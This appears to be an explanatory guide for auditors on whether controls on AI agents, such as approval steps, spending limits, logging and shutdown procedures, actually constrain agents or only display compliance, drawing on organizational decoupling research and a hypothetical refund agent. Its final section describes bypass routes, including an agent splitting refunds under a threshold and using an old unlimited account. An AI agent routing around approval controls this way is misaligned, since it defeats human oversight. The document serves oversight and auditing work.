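# How to tell whether AI agent controls constrain behavior or only display compliance

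## Why organizations adopt controls that do not govern their work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools, not only by producing text. A retailer might use one to issue refunds, and a software firm might use one to write and run code. Because such actions can do damage before anyone notices, organizations adopt agent controls, which are measures meant to limit or correct an agent's actions, such as a spending limit or a human approval step.

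Some controls on AI agents satisfy a customer, a board or a regulator without changing what the agent does. An examiner, meaning an auditor, evaluator, regulator or anyone else who judges the controls, has to distinguish these from controls that do change the agent's behavior, and the paperwork can look the same for both. Sociologists have studied this problem in schools, hospitals and corporations since the 1970s. They call it decoupling, a lasting gap between an organization's formal structure and what it does or achieves.

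### Agents and the controls on them

There is no settled definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual features as some independent planning, and actions over several steps toward a user's goal. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed a stricter definition to decide which products to catalogue. Among other things, a product had to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own and have write access to a computer, so that it could change things as well as read them. Thirty widely used products met their criteria.

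IMDA separates an agent's action-space, the range of actions open to it, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides when and how to act. The two can come apart. An agent that can only read one database but plans every step for itself has a small action-space and a lot of autonomy; an agent that can move money but must follow a fixed procedure is the reverse. Controls can work on either. The main kinds are these:

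- Permissions settle which tools, systems and data an agent can reach. A coding assistant that already has the latest documentation may not need web search, so its owner leaves web search out.
- Limits cap what the agent can do with the access it has. A purchasing agent might have a ceiling of $1,000 a day.
- Approvals hold an action until a person agrees to it, typically before the agent deletes data for good or makes a payment.
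- Logs and monitoring record what the agent did and flag what looks odd. An alert might go to the security team when an agent tries to open a database it has no right to open.
- Shutdown procedures take a malfunctioning agent offline. An operator stops it, cancels its credentials and passes its unfinished jobs to a person.

Commercial products differ a good deal in which of these they offer. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of the 30 products. Four had no documented stop option even though they run autonomously, and on some business platforms the only choice is to stop every agent at once. Approvals are patchy too. HubSpot's agent builder, Breeze, requires approval by default when a customer sets up an agent, yet agents that start automatically, say when a record changes, can run in the background without it. So an approval control can exist,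 and be on by default, and still not stand in the path of some of the agent's work. (These findings come from public documents and letters to developers. Nobody on the project tested how the agents behave.)

### Structure for the sake of legitimacy

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the classic explanation of why an organization would go to the trouble of setting up a control and then let work bypass it.

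An organization's formal structure (its departments, policies, programs and official goals) is distinct from its day-to-day work. Theorists once assumed that formal structure spread because it was the best way to coordinate complicated work. But researchers who looked inside organizations kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody carried out, and inspections too vague to coordinate much. If formal structure often fails to coordinate the work, then coordination can't fully explain why organizations have so much formal structure.

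Meyer and Rowan's other reason is legitimacy. People in a society share beliefs about what a proper organization has, such as a personnel department, a safety program, and qualified accountants. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs myths, though they may be true, because people take them for granted as the right means to some end without waiting to see results. An organization with the expected elements finds it easier to get money and support and is more likely to survive, whatever those elements do for the work, while one without them looks negligent. Their plainest example is No Smoking signs, which a building needs to avoid charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforces the rule. Economic forecasts play a similar role. Investors may find a plan more credible with a forecast attached even if nobody has read it, and if the plan fails, the managers can show that they were prudent.

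The structures that organizations are expected to adopt conflict with their work. They are general, so they may not suit a particular case, such as when a required curriculum doesn't fit the pupils in a class. They also cost money without increasing output, and they contradict one another because they come from different sources. Agent controls create a similar conflict. A company buys an agent largely for its speed, and requiring a person to approve each sensitive action takes some of that speed away. In its guidance, IMDA calls continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale.

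Meyer and Rowan consider four ways an organization can respond when the structure expected of it conflicts with its work, and find all four inadequate. It can refuse the structure, but then it loses the support that comes with it. It can follow the rules rigidly and shut out the outside world, but people eventually notice that it can't deal with that world. It can admit that its structure and work don't match, but this destroys the legitimacy it wanted. It can promise reform, but this concedes that the present arrangement is wrong. The solution that lasts is to keep the structure, let the work adapt to practical needs, and avoid looking closely at the gap between them.

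They explain this in three of their numbered propositions about "institutionalized" organizations, those whose success depends more on meeting shared expectations than on efficient output.

- Proposition 4: because attempts to control and coordinate the work would produce conflict and cost legitimacy, these organizations separate their structures from their activities, and from each other.
- Proposition 5: the more an organization's structure comes from such myths, the more elaborately it displays confidence, satisfaction and good faith, to its own people and to outsiders.
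- Proposition 6: these organizations try to keep inspection and evaluation to a minimum, whether by their own managers or by anyone else.

How far this applies to an organization depends on how easily others can judge what it produces. Meyer and Rowan point out that a buyer can inspect a car and reject it, while a high school graduate is much harder to discredit. People can often check an agent's own work easily, for example by confirming that a refund went out. The agent's controls seem harder to judge, because nobody sees the harm they prevent. If the theory is right, decoupling should appear in the controls sooner than in the agent's ordinary work.

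The paper also lists signs of decoupling. Organizations make their goals vague or replace results with categories, as when hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them. Performance data disappear from view; hospitals, for example, try to ignore their cure rates. Inspection becomes a ritual, and managers delegate activities to professionals and stop watching. In a company that runs agents, the equivalents might be a policy that promises "responsible use" without defining a breach, or an approval process in which nobody counts refusals. These signs justify little more than suspicion, because Meyer and Rowan offer them as familiar illustrations in a theoretical paper with no data of its own, and a new or underfunded program could show all of them.

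Outsiders such as accreditors, boards and government agencies also tend to accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because a stable relationship is easier than constant checking. This applies to examiners too, since they are part of the audience the structure exists for.

Meyer and Rowan don't consider this organized lying, and they write that the confidence ceremony generates "is in no way fraudulent". People who believe in the structure also work hard behind the scenes to keep things running, often by bending the rules, and faith in the structure may be the most sensible way to get their best efforts. The paper takes no position on whether loosely coupled organizations serve society worse overall. Later writers are more critical. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) describes decoupling, as originally conceived, as a conscious disconnect, and adds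 that organizations that decouple must avoid close inspection or risk being exposed as frauds.

### Why the controls look alike

Organizations also tend to adopt the same structures as one another. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 paper, name three pressures behind this. Coercive pressure comes from whoever has power over the organization, such as a state or a large customer. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when nobody knows what works and copying a respected peer looks safe. Normative pressure comes through the professions, whose members learn one idea of good practice and carry it from employer to employer. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, describes how DiMaggio and Powell watched this happen at WNET, New York's public television station. WNET had lost much of its government money under the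 Reagan administration and had critics in Washington to placate. Consultants told it to replace its many small departments with a more top-down structure, and it ended up looking like any other broadcaster. With agent controls, the pressure might come from a big client that insists on a certificate, or from a security officer who brings the checklist from her last job.

The evidence for the general claim is less clear than its fame suggests. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that, three decades on, researchers had measured similarity in so many ways that it was hard to tell how well the claim had held up. If every company in an industry has the same approval policy, an examiner may be able to infer how the policy spread, but very little about whether it works.

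*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) applies Meyer and Rowan's argument to AI. It proposes that growing regulatory pressure is accompanied by more visible governance structures (ethics committees, audit procedures, formal reporting) but not by a matching gain in operational control. This hypothesis has not yet been tested. Formal structures can also be followed by changes in practice. Research by the sociologist Lauren Edelman found that after American employment equity laws led organizations to change their structures, their practices later changed too, even though the organizations had a large say in what compliance meant.

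### Two kinds of gap

The gap discussed so far is between a policy and what people do. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy-practice decoupling and distinguish it from means-ends decoupling, in which the organization carries out the policy but the policy does not achieve its purpose. They argue that means-ends decoupling is now more common and more consequential.

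A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. To reduce fraud, company policy requires a person to approve any refund above $500.

Suppose the engineers connected the approval step to refunds that customers request by chat, but not to refunds that the agent starts itself when a parcel goes missing. Large refunds of the second kind then go out without anyone reviewing them. This is an example of policy-practice decoupling, in which a policy exists but practice doesn't follow it.

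Suppose instead that the approval step works as written on every refund above $500. Fraudsters learn the threshold and start claiming $480. The approvers do their job carefully, but fraud losses stay the same. This is means-ends decoupling, and an examiner who checked only whether approvals took place would find the company fully compliant.

In *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, a review of research on decoupling, Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022) argue that increasing monitoring pushes organizations to implement policies they first adopted for show. The organizations then put in real effort but may still miss the goal. For example, British police forces introduced part-time working but saw only a marginal rise in part-time posts, and the partners in a research consortium committed substantial resources to a joint project that still failed. Where the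 link from means to ends is hard to see, Bromley and Powell expect internal structures to grow more complicated, reform to continue indefinitely, and resources to shift away from the organization's core goals. At the retailer, this might mean adding a layer of review after each bad quarter without reducing fraud.

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to calling a means-ends gap "decoupling" at all. They were replying to Frank Wijen, who had argued that enforcing compliance can itself make the goal harder to reach. Their reasoning is that Meyer and Rowan were explaining how organizations win legitimacy, whereas a control that runs but doesn't work is a technical failure of design and performance, with different remedies. The question of vocabulary matters little to an examiner, but the point about remedies seems right. Telling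 either retailer to try harder would be useless, because the one with the unconnected approval step has to connect it and the one with the $480 claims has to design a better control.

Their other objection, that symbolic adoption can be a step toward real adoption, is stronger. Managers who make a public promise may eventually have to keep it, because critics can hold them to it. This is a good reason to keep the word "lasting" in the definition of decoupling. A shutdown procedure that nobody has rehearsed one month after adoption is weaker evidence of decoupling than one that nobody has rehearsed in three years.

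### Faking it and muddling through

Meyer and Rowan thought the people inside decoupled organizations were mostly sincere, but much of the later research treated decoupling as calculated deception. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) investigated the question in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, a study of 17 multinational corporations in seven industries. They grouped firms of similar size in the same industry for comparison. All the firms had adopted policies on corporate social responsibility, but they differed in how far they had carried them out. Between late 2005 and early 2007, the researchers held 359 interviews, 169 with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaign groups, regulators and unions.

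The researchers used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis. This method scores how fully each firm belongs to certain sets, such as firms whose managers agree with one another, and then searches for combinations of memberships associated with an outcome. The researchers looked at four conditions: how easily a firm could hide what it was doing, whether outsiders agreed about what they wanted from it, whether managers saw the policy as an opportunity or mainly as a way to reduce risk, and whether managers agreed among themselves. Two combinations of these conditions were associated with decoupling.

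Three firms were faking their commitment to social responsibility. They could hide their practices fairly easily, and their managers saw social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk. In all three, the unit in charge of it was part of an outward-facing department, either communications or corporate relations. Not everyone at these firms was cynical. The compliance executive at one of them, a mining company, wanted his colleagues to take safety and the environment more seriously, but he could not persuade a management team that cared about the financial bottom line.

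Three other firms were muddling through. Their managers disagreed about what the policy meant, outsiders disagreed about what they wanted, and local managers improvised. Crilly and colleagues found little sign that headquarters meant to deceive anyone, and this kind of decoupling occurred even where it would have been hard to hide. An environmental campaigner who had visited one firm's factories in China concluded that headquarters itself lacked information about conditions there.

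Outside pressure did not determine whether companies implemented their policies. Two food companies in the study faced the same divided stakeholders and were equally able to conceal what they did, but one implemented its policy while the other only pretended to. The company that implemented its policy saw business opportunities in doing so.

This study is small, with three firms on each path, and it predates AI agents. The two paths account for slightly more than half of the decoupling in the sample (a coverage score of 0.58, where 1 would be all of it), and the researchers say their method cannot establish causation. One bank had everything the researchers associated with implementation and still did poorly. It adopted its policy later than the rest, in 2004, and its ratings improved afterward, much as Haack and Schoeneborn would expect.

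Still, a gap does not reveal anyone's intent. A manager may have left the retailer's approval step unconnected to keep refunds fast, and shown auditors the policy knowing that nothing enforced it. Or two teams may each have assumed that the other had connected it. The agent's logs would be identical, so an examiner who wants to allege deceit needs other evidence of who knew about the gap, when they knew, and what they told outsiders afterward. The remedy also depends on the cause. Outsiders need to see more of how the agent is run if people are hiding something, whereas two confused teams need somebody with the authority to decide how it is set up. A control can also fail while everyone around it believes in it, so their sincerity is not evidence that it works.

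### What makes a control substantive

So an examiner needs a standard that does not depend on motives. A control is substantive if removing it would change what the agent does. The opposite is ceremonial adoption, in which an organization adopts a control for the legitimacy it brings, with little effect on the work. A spending limit that a company introduces purely to please a client is still substantive if the agent would otherwise spend more.

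To judge whether a control is substantive, we have to compare what happens with and without it in the situations it exists for, even if those situations did not arise. Suppose the retailer's agent sends 60 refunds for approval in one month and the reviewers refuse 9 (the numbers are invented). Without the approval step, those 9 refunds would have gone out, so the control is substantive. If the reviewers had instead approved all 60, removing the step would only have made that month's refunds faster. But all 60 claims may have been honest, so we would still need to know what the reviewers would have done with a plainly false one.

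Logging an agent's action doesn't change the action. Reviewing the log begins to constrain the agent when somebody acts on what they find, for instance by narrowing the agent's permissions.

Under this definition, whether a control governs the agent is also a separate question from whether it reduces harm. The approval step for refunds above $500 still stops bad refunds over that amount, so it changes what the agent does, but fraudsters avoid it by filing $480 claims, and the company loses as much money as before.

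Overlapping controls can cause the opposite error, making effective controls look useless. If the retailer's payment processor also refuses any refund above $500 that lacks a reviewer's sign-off, removing either company's block alone changes nothing, but removing both lets those refunds through. An examiner who tested each block only on its own would wrongly conclude that neither matters, so overlapping controls need to be tested together as well as individually.

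## Where compliance research says to expect empty programs

Comparing what an agent does with and without a control takes time and access. Few examiners will be able to do it for every control at every company, so they have to decide where to look hardest. Research on corporate compliance can help them decide where to start. Researchers have tracked which organizations carried out their promises, in a few cases across hundreds of firms, but they studied air pollution, share buybacks and workplace diversity, not AI agents. A company that matches every warning sign they found may still have controls that work.

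### Inspections, threats and past record

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, come closest to the examiner's problem. They studied U.S. industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to police themselves. Such a promise is easy to make, and Short and Toffel asked under what conditions facilities kept it.

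Short and Toffel conclude that organizations are more likely to follow through when regulators watch them and their competitors closely, and when they adopt self-regulation without an explicit threat. They explain this by arguing that some enforcement tools strengthen an organization's own sense that it ought to comply, while others weaken it. This is plausible, because a plant manager who adopts self-regulation under threat of a penalty may mainly want to avoid the penalty.

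The two conditions can be hard to separate in practice. A regulator's letter may contain an explicit threat, which counts against follow-through, but it also shows the company that it is being watched, which counts in favor of follow-through. An examiner should therefore hesitate to mark a company down for introducing its agent controls the week after such a letter arrived.

The result on past record is more useful. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through on their promises, which Short and Toffel see as a substantial limit on using self-regulation to reform struggling organizations. An examiner can also often find out about past compliance before arriving. For a company that runs agents, the record might include earlier security incidents, or audit findings that it marked as closed and then had to reopen.

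Two cautions apply to all of these results. Facilities that volunteer without being threatened may be better run to begin with, in which case the absence of a threat gets credit for good management. And a compliance record depends partly on the inspectors. If they went easier on plants that had volunteered, the promise would look more effective than it was. (Who pays the inspector matters too, as researchers found in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.)

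Separate evidence that visibility matters comes from finance. In a share buyback, a company announces that it may purchase a certain amount of its own stock. American companies don't have to complete these programs, and until 2004 they didn't have to disclose whether they were buying anything. That year, the Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring them to report their purchases every quarter. Simkovic (2007), in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*, tracked the 365 programs announced in 2004 and found that companies were more likely to complete their programs than before the rule.

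This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else in 2004 may have led companies to buy. Still, the rule required only a report. If disclosure alone can change behavior, a company that must tell an outsider how often its reviewers refuse an agent's requests is less worrying than one where nobody counts the refusals.

### Who loses if the control works

Companies under similar scrutiny behave differently, so visibility can't be the whole explanation. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) examined who inside a company would lose something if the company carried out its policy.

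They also studied buybacks in the years before companies had to report them. In the late 1980s, investors were pressing American companies to show that managers were not wasting spare cash on acquisitions and perks. Announcing a buyback was a good way to show this because it promised to return the cash to shareholders. The board approved a written plan that stated how many shares the company might buy but set no deadline. A chief executive could therefore gain investors' approval by announcing the plan and still keep control of the money.

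Westphal and Zajac followed 412 large and medium-sized companies, which adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. Over the five years after adopting a plan, companies bought an average of 9 percent per year of the shares the plan allowed them to buy. At that rate, a company would buy less than half the shares in five years.

They then looked at what distinguished the firms that bought less. One factor was the chief executive's power over the board, which they measured with an index of four things: how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after the chief executive, whether the same person also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Another was whether the firm shared directors with companies that had themselves left buybacks undone. They also checked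 whether the firm had previously adopted a long-term incentive plan for executives and then not used it. (Such plans were supposed to tie executives' pay to performance. In their earlier research, Westphal and Zajac found that 54 percent of them were never implemented at all.)

All three were associated with less buying. Westphal and Zajac write that internal politics predicts decoupling strongly, but the coefficients are small. A firm whose chief executive was one standard deviation more powerful than average bought about 0.4 percentage points less of its available stock each year, compared with the average of 9 percent. The effect of shared directors was larger. Firms that shared directors with firms that had bought nothing bought about 2 points less than those that shared directors with firms that had completed their buybacks, and about 3.5 points less if their chief executive was also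 one standard deviation more powerful than average. Firms that had neglected incentive plans in the past bought about 1 point less. Past neglect of buybacks was a weaker predictor and was significant on its own in only one of the four models. Westphal and Zajac also used one-tailed tests for their hypotheses, which are easier to pass than the usual two-tailed tests.

The effects are fairly consistent in direction but modest in size. Knowing that a company has a dominant chief executive would barely change an examiner's estimate of whether its program is empty. The estimate should change somewhat more if the company has shelved a similar policy before and its directors have watched other companies do the same.

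In earlier work, Westphal and Zajac found that the stock market could reward a company for announcing a governance policy even when the company never carried it out. A company that has done this once has learned that nobody checks, and it can do the same with a different policy. Something similar could happen with AI agents if a client accepts a written approval policy, signs the contract and never asks about the policy again.

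*Why Do Some Firms Announce Stock Buybacks But Not Follow Through?* (2015), an article from Southern Methodist University, describes the work of a researcher named Jacobsen, who treats a buyback announcement as a way to attract attention to undervalued shares. A popular company already has that attention, so it has to back up its claim by actually buying shares. For a neglected company, the announcement alone may be enough, so on this account an unfinished buyback may have served its purpose rather than been mere ceremony.

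Financial trouble is another explanation for empty programs. The Illinois News Bureau, the University of Illinois's press service, reported on a study of more than 7,600 buyback programs from 1980 to 2000, in which companies showing signs of financial distress were less likely to follow through. Some may have never intended to, and others may have run out of money. Either way, a company that is cutting costs is a good place to check whether anyone still staffs the approval queue.

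These rival explanations are also a reason not to count unused controls as empty. If nobody has triggered an agent's shutdown procedure, the agent may not yet have misbehaved badly enough to need it.

This research is a reason to ask who gives something up when an agent control works. The hypothetical retailer requires a person to approve refunds above $500. If the head of customer service earns a bonus for fast refunds and also decides which refunds go to a reviewer, that control deserves a close look, however sincerely she wants to prevent fraud. If the finance department instead sets the rule and bears the fraud losses, it has less reason to weaken the control.

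### Somebody whose job it is

A policy can also have no effect because nobody is responsible for carrying it out. The best evidence on this comes from *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006), which examined what happened after American employers adopted programs to bring more women and black employees into management.

The researchers surveyed a sample of larger private employers' workplaces about when each had started and stopped seven kinds of program. They matched the answers with the annual federal reports that these employers must file on the race and sex of their workforce in broad job categories. This gave them data on 708 workplaces between 1971 and 2002, with a median of 25 years for each.

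The seven programs fell into three groups. Affirmative action plans (which typically come with an officer to run them), full-time diversity staff, and diversity committees made a person or group responsible for progress. Diversity training and diversity ratings in managers' performance reviews were meant to change how individual managers thought. Networking and mentoring programs were meant to reduce isolation.

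Diversity among managers increased most broadly after workplaces made someone responsible for it. Training and performance ratings were the least effective, and networking and mentoring had modest effects. Putting someone in charge of results also made the other programs, including training, more effective. Widely used programs were not necessarily effective. By 2002, 39 percent of the workplaces trained their managers, but only 11 percent had full-time diversity staff.

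The statistical method compares each workplace with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything constant, such as its industry. It can't separate the effects of changes that happen together. If a new chief executive who cares about diversity appoints a diversity manager and starts promoting more women in the same year, the method will attribute the promotions to the appointment. Interviewees were also recalling decisions from decades earlier, although the results held up when the researchers used only the years from 1990. The federal reports also put nearly all managers into one category, so some of the gains may have been in the lowest management jobs.

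Even so, the study is large, and the researchers measured a real outcome, who became a manager, while much compliance research measures whether a program exists. The difference matters because companies often leave programs unfinished. Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen surveyed large Australian businesses about their systems for complying with competition and consumer law and found that many had only partly put them in place. The companies were reporting on themselves, so they probably overstated how much they had done.

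For AI agents, the finding suggests that a named person should be able to narrow an agent's permissions the same day, without first persuading the team that depends on it. A training course that tells employees to supervise AI responsibly more closely resembles the programs that had little effect. Committees are harder to judge. Diversity committees were among the structures that worked in this study, but their job was to monitor progress, and an AI committee that meets to approve policy wording may not be doing that.

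### What people inside AI companies report

Research on AI companies mostly supports this picture, though the evidence is weaker. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI workers at technology companies. These workers met little open hostility, but colleagues often said they were happy to help and then didn't make the requested changes.

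The workers could recommend that a team delay a product or collect better data, but they had no authority to require anything. The product manager controlled the time and money, and leadership had usually already set a launch date. Teams often came to them at the end, after training a model, when they could only scramble or delay. One former engineer said that no vice president was willing to stand up for her team if it meant getting in the way of somebody's launch.

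Performance metrics made this worse. Companies rewarded teams for revenue or monthly users, and a worker who wanted to slow something down had to prove with numbers that doing so would pay. One intern, whose job was to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, never saw anyone succeed in showing this.

The third barrier was constant reorganization. The same intern had three bosses in a three-month internship. Since the ethics workers depended on personal relationships to get anything done, they lost their allies in each reshuffle, along with any memory of what earlier teams had tried.

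Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director who oversaw a lot of automation and had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said he had never needed to, because the company was well managed and fairness problems rarely came up. Academics had publicly criticized the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms, though he may well have believed what he said.

The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, often because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The direction of the bias is hard to tell, because people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, but the companies with the most to hide may have had the strictest agreements.

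Reviews of the wider research report similar problems. *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (Horneber, 2025) concludes that responsible AI's frequent failures can be explained by both kinds of decoupling: policies that nobody carries out, and policies that people carry out without achieving their goal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025, more than 120 of which mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners in some of the studies feared that their processes were becoming box-checking exercises because they had too little time and staff to do them properly. Startups had a harder time than large companies because many were struggling to survive. In finance, hiring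 and healthcare, where the law already applied, organizations often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to do it.

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments, so more than 120 studies are weaker evidence than they might seem. When many researchers ask similar people similar questions, the answers can agree without showing how often programs fail or what would fix them. Someone who works on responsible AI can tell that her recommendation wasn't acted on more easily than she can judge whether her company is typical.

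This research is also about AI ethics programs rather than agents. The people it studied test models for bias, try to make them explainable and write documentation, usually before a product launches. A control on an agent has to work every day, on each action it covers. Some of the barriers probably carry over. A team facing a launch deadline may skip connecting an approval step just as it may skip a fairness test, and after a reorganization an agent's alerts may go to the inbox of a team that no longer exists. The trouble with metrics may carry over less. There is no agreed way to measure fairness, but a company can count how many payments above its limit went out without a reviewer, so difficulty is a poor excuse for never having counted.

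### When an empty program fills up

One serious objection to using this research to single out companies is that it could discourage people who are trying to turn an empty program into a real one. Haack and Schoeneborn argued that symbolic adoption can be a step toward real adoption. If so, an examiner who treats an empty program as a sham could set back that work.

András Tilcsik made the best-known case for this in *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), a study of a government agency in a post-communist country. Under outside pressure, the agency adopted formal rules for allocating its money, but its senior officials disliked the rules and largely ignored them. To make the new system look credible, the agency hired people who understood it. These recruits believed in the rules, and as they gained influence, the agency started to follow the rules.

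In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue that when a company describes its social responsibility in terms it doesn't yet live up to, the talk can still help bring about the change. There is some evidence for this in hiring. Kalev and colleagues cite Jonathan Leonard's study of 3,091 federal contractors that had set wildly optimistic goals for hiring women and black workers. Almost no employer meets such goals, but Leonard found that they had positive effects anyway. An examiner who checked only whether these employers met their targets would have failed almost all of them, including those whose targets had changed whom they hired.

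Responsible AI may be following the same path. Deng and colleagues report that earlier studies often found corporate AI principles decoupled from technical teams' daily work, while studies since 2023 describe dedicated jobs, mandatory checklists, internal audits and oversight boards. Some employers now include documentation in practitioners' performance targets. Deng and colleagues see these changes as real but incomplete progress.

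Perhaps it is, but companies would also add checklists and boards if they were getting better at displaying compliance. Studies that ask practitioners which processes exist can't easily show which is happening. One study in the review found that fairness testing had become a habit for developers, which is better evidence than a new steering committee because it describes something people do.

Tilcsik's case also depended on recruits staying and gaining power, which may not happen at AI companies. The ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed looked like similar recruits, who believed in a program their employer may have set up partly for show. But they had little authority and kept losing allies to reorganizations. One had started his company's AI ethics work and then left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower without protection.

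The objection is a reason to look at whether a control is improving as well as how it works now. If a company's shutdown procedure is weak, but the engineer responsible for it has more authority than she had a year ago and has already closed some of the gaps she found, the procedure may well be becoming effective. If the same gaps appear in three annual reviews under three different owners, the company has had enough time to fix them. Meanwhile the agent is still acting, and a promise to connect the approval step next year doesn't stop a bad refund today. An examiner can give a company credit for improving and still test the control as it stands.

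The table gives a rough judgment of how much each predictor should influence where an examiner looks first. The last column applies the findings to agents by analogy, because nobody has yet tested these predictors on agent controls.

| Predictor of an empty program | Strength of the evidence | Where to look first in a company that runs agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has both responsibility and authority | Moderate. Kalev and colleagues followed 708 workplaces for decades, and interviews at AI companies agree. | Controls with no named owner, or with an owner who can only advise |
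| Poor compliance record | Moderate. Short and Toffel found a significant effect, but in one area of regulation. | Companies with repeated incidents or reopened audit findings |
| Outsiders can't see whether the company follows through | Limited to moderate. Simkovic's before-and-after result supports it, and so does Short and Toffel's finding on heavy surveillance. | Controls whose refusals, overrides and failures nobody reports |
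| The company, or others on which its directors sit, has shelved similar policies | Limited. Westphal and Zajac found fairly consistent but small effects. | Newer controls at a company that let an older one lapse |
| A powerful executive loses discretion if the control works | Limited. The effect in Westphal and Zajac was very small on its own. | Controls that the head of the business unit using the agent can switch off |
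| Launch pressure, competing metrics and reorganizations | Suggestive. The evidence is mostly interviews, about AI ethics work. | Agents that went live in a hurry, and alerts that go to teams that have since changed |
| The company adopted the program under direct threat | Limited. Short and Toffel found less follow-through under an explicit threat, but a threat can come with closer surveillance, which went with more. | No special priority on this ground alone |

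## Turning an agent policy into claims that can be tested

Suppose a company writes in its AI agent policy that "high-risk actions are subject to human oversight". This claim is hard to disprove, because the company decides which actions are high-risk and almost anything can count as oversight. IMDA, for instance, describes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to a person who observes an agent that needs no approval. The company could truthfully claim "human oversight" at any of these levels.

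So before testing anything, an examiner has to rewrite the sentence as a claim that could turn out to be wrong.

### The refund agent

The hypothetical retailer needs some more detail from here on, and all of its numbers are still invented. Its agent makes 200,000 refund decisions a month. The agent may now pay up to $200 alone, rather than $500, and about 10,000 larger refunds a month go to a human reviewer. The retailer's written policy is the sentence about high-risk actions. A testable version might read:

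> When any of the company's AI agents starts a refund above $200, the payment service holds the refund until a reviewer approves it. The only exception is a product recall, for which the finance director may waive approval in writing for up to 30 days. For each refund, the payment service records the agent, the order, the amount, the reviewer, the decision and the time.

This version has six parts, and different evidence would disprove each of them.

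| Part of the claim | In the refund example | Evidence that would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Any of the company's AI agents | An agent that pays refunds and has no approval step |
| Actions covered | Refunds above $200 | A kind of large refund, such as for lost parcels, that never reaches a reviewer |
| Control | A reviewer's approval | A refund that software approved because the reviewer took too long |
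| Point where it acts | In the payment service, before the money leaves | An approval with a later time than the payment |
| Permitted exceptions | Recalls, with a written waiver of up to 30 days | A waiver still in use after 45 days |
| Record | Agent, order, amount, reviewer, decision, time | A payment with no matching entry |

The retailer chose the $200 threshold. IMDA lists making payments among the irreversible actions that might need a person's approval. On a strict reading, a reviewer would have to approve even a $20 refund. Elsewhere, IMDA gives the example of payments above a preset amount. Either rule may be reasonable, but the company has to write down which one it means.

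Exceptions deserve particular attention because companies often don't think of them as exceptions. One example is how the system handles a refund request at 3 a.m., when no reviewer is working. IMDA suggests refusing the action by default when the approval process fails. If the retailer's engineers have instead set refunds to go through after 24 hours without an answer, the claim has to include that exception, which makes it much weaker.

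The examiner should get the company to agree to the wording before testing starts. Otherwise a bad result may lead to an argument about what the policy meant. But the company also has an interest in a narrow claim. "A reviewer approves every refund above $200 that a customer requests by chat" could be perfectly true while lost-parcel refunds go out unseen. It helps to keep the original policy sentence next to the claim and list whatever the claim leaves out. (Scope matters in the same way for an ISO 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report.)

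### Finding bypasses on paper

A bypass is an action that went ahead without the control that should have covered it. An examiner can find many possible bypasses just by reading about how the system works.

Suppose the retailer owes a customer $380 for one order, and the agent pays it as two refunds of $190. Neither is above the limit, so no reviewer sees them. The claim above is still true, since no single refund above $200 went out without approval. Both the control and the claim need fixing, and the claim should cover the total refunded on one order, say within 30 days. The agent may be processing each returned item separately rather than evading the limit. Under the wider wording, though, a customer who honestly returns two $190 coats will have to wait for a reviewer.

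An older account can also provide a way around the limit. The engineers may have attached the approval step to the account that the agent now uses to reach the payment service, while an account from an early pilot still works and has no limit. Any software that holds the old access key could then pay out $2,000. This risk is visible on paper when the limit applies to one account rather than to the whole payment service.

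Or the marketing department may have set up its own agent to send goodwill payments to unhappy customers. Nobody connected it to the approval step, because the people who run that step don't know it exists.

An examiner can usually find such routes more easily by starting from the money than from the agent. The examiner can list every form a refund can take, including store credit, gift cards and replacement goods, then every account that can trigger it, then the control on each route. IMDA recommends similar mapping, called taint tracing, to follow untrusted data through an agent system. It also gives an example of two agents in conflict, in which a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. An examiner mapping this system would want to know whether the support agent can offer a gift card if a refund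 is blocked.

This exercise covers what auditors call design effectiveness, which is whether a control would meet its aim if it ran as described. Logs and tests are needed to establish operating effectiveness, which is whether the control ran as described throughout the period.

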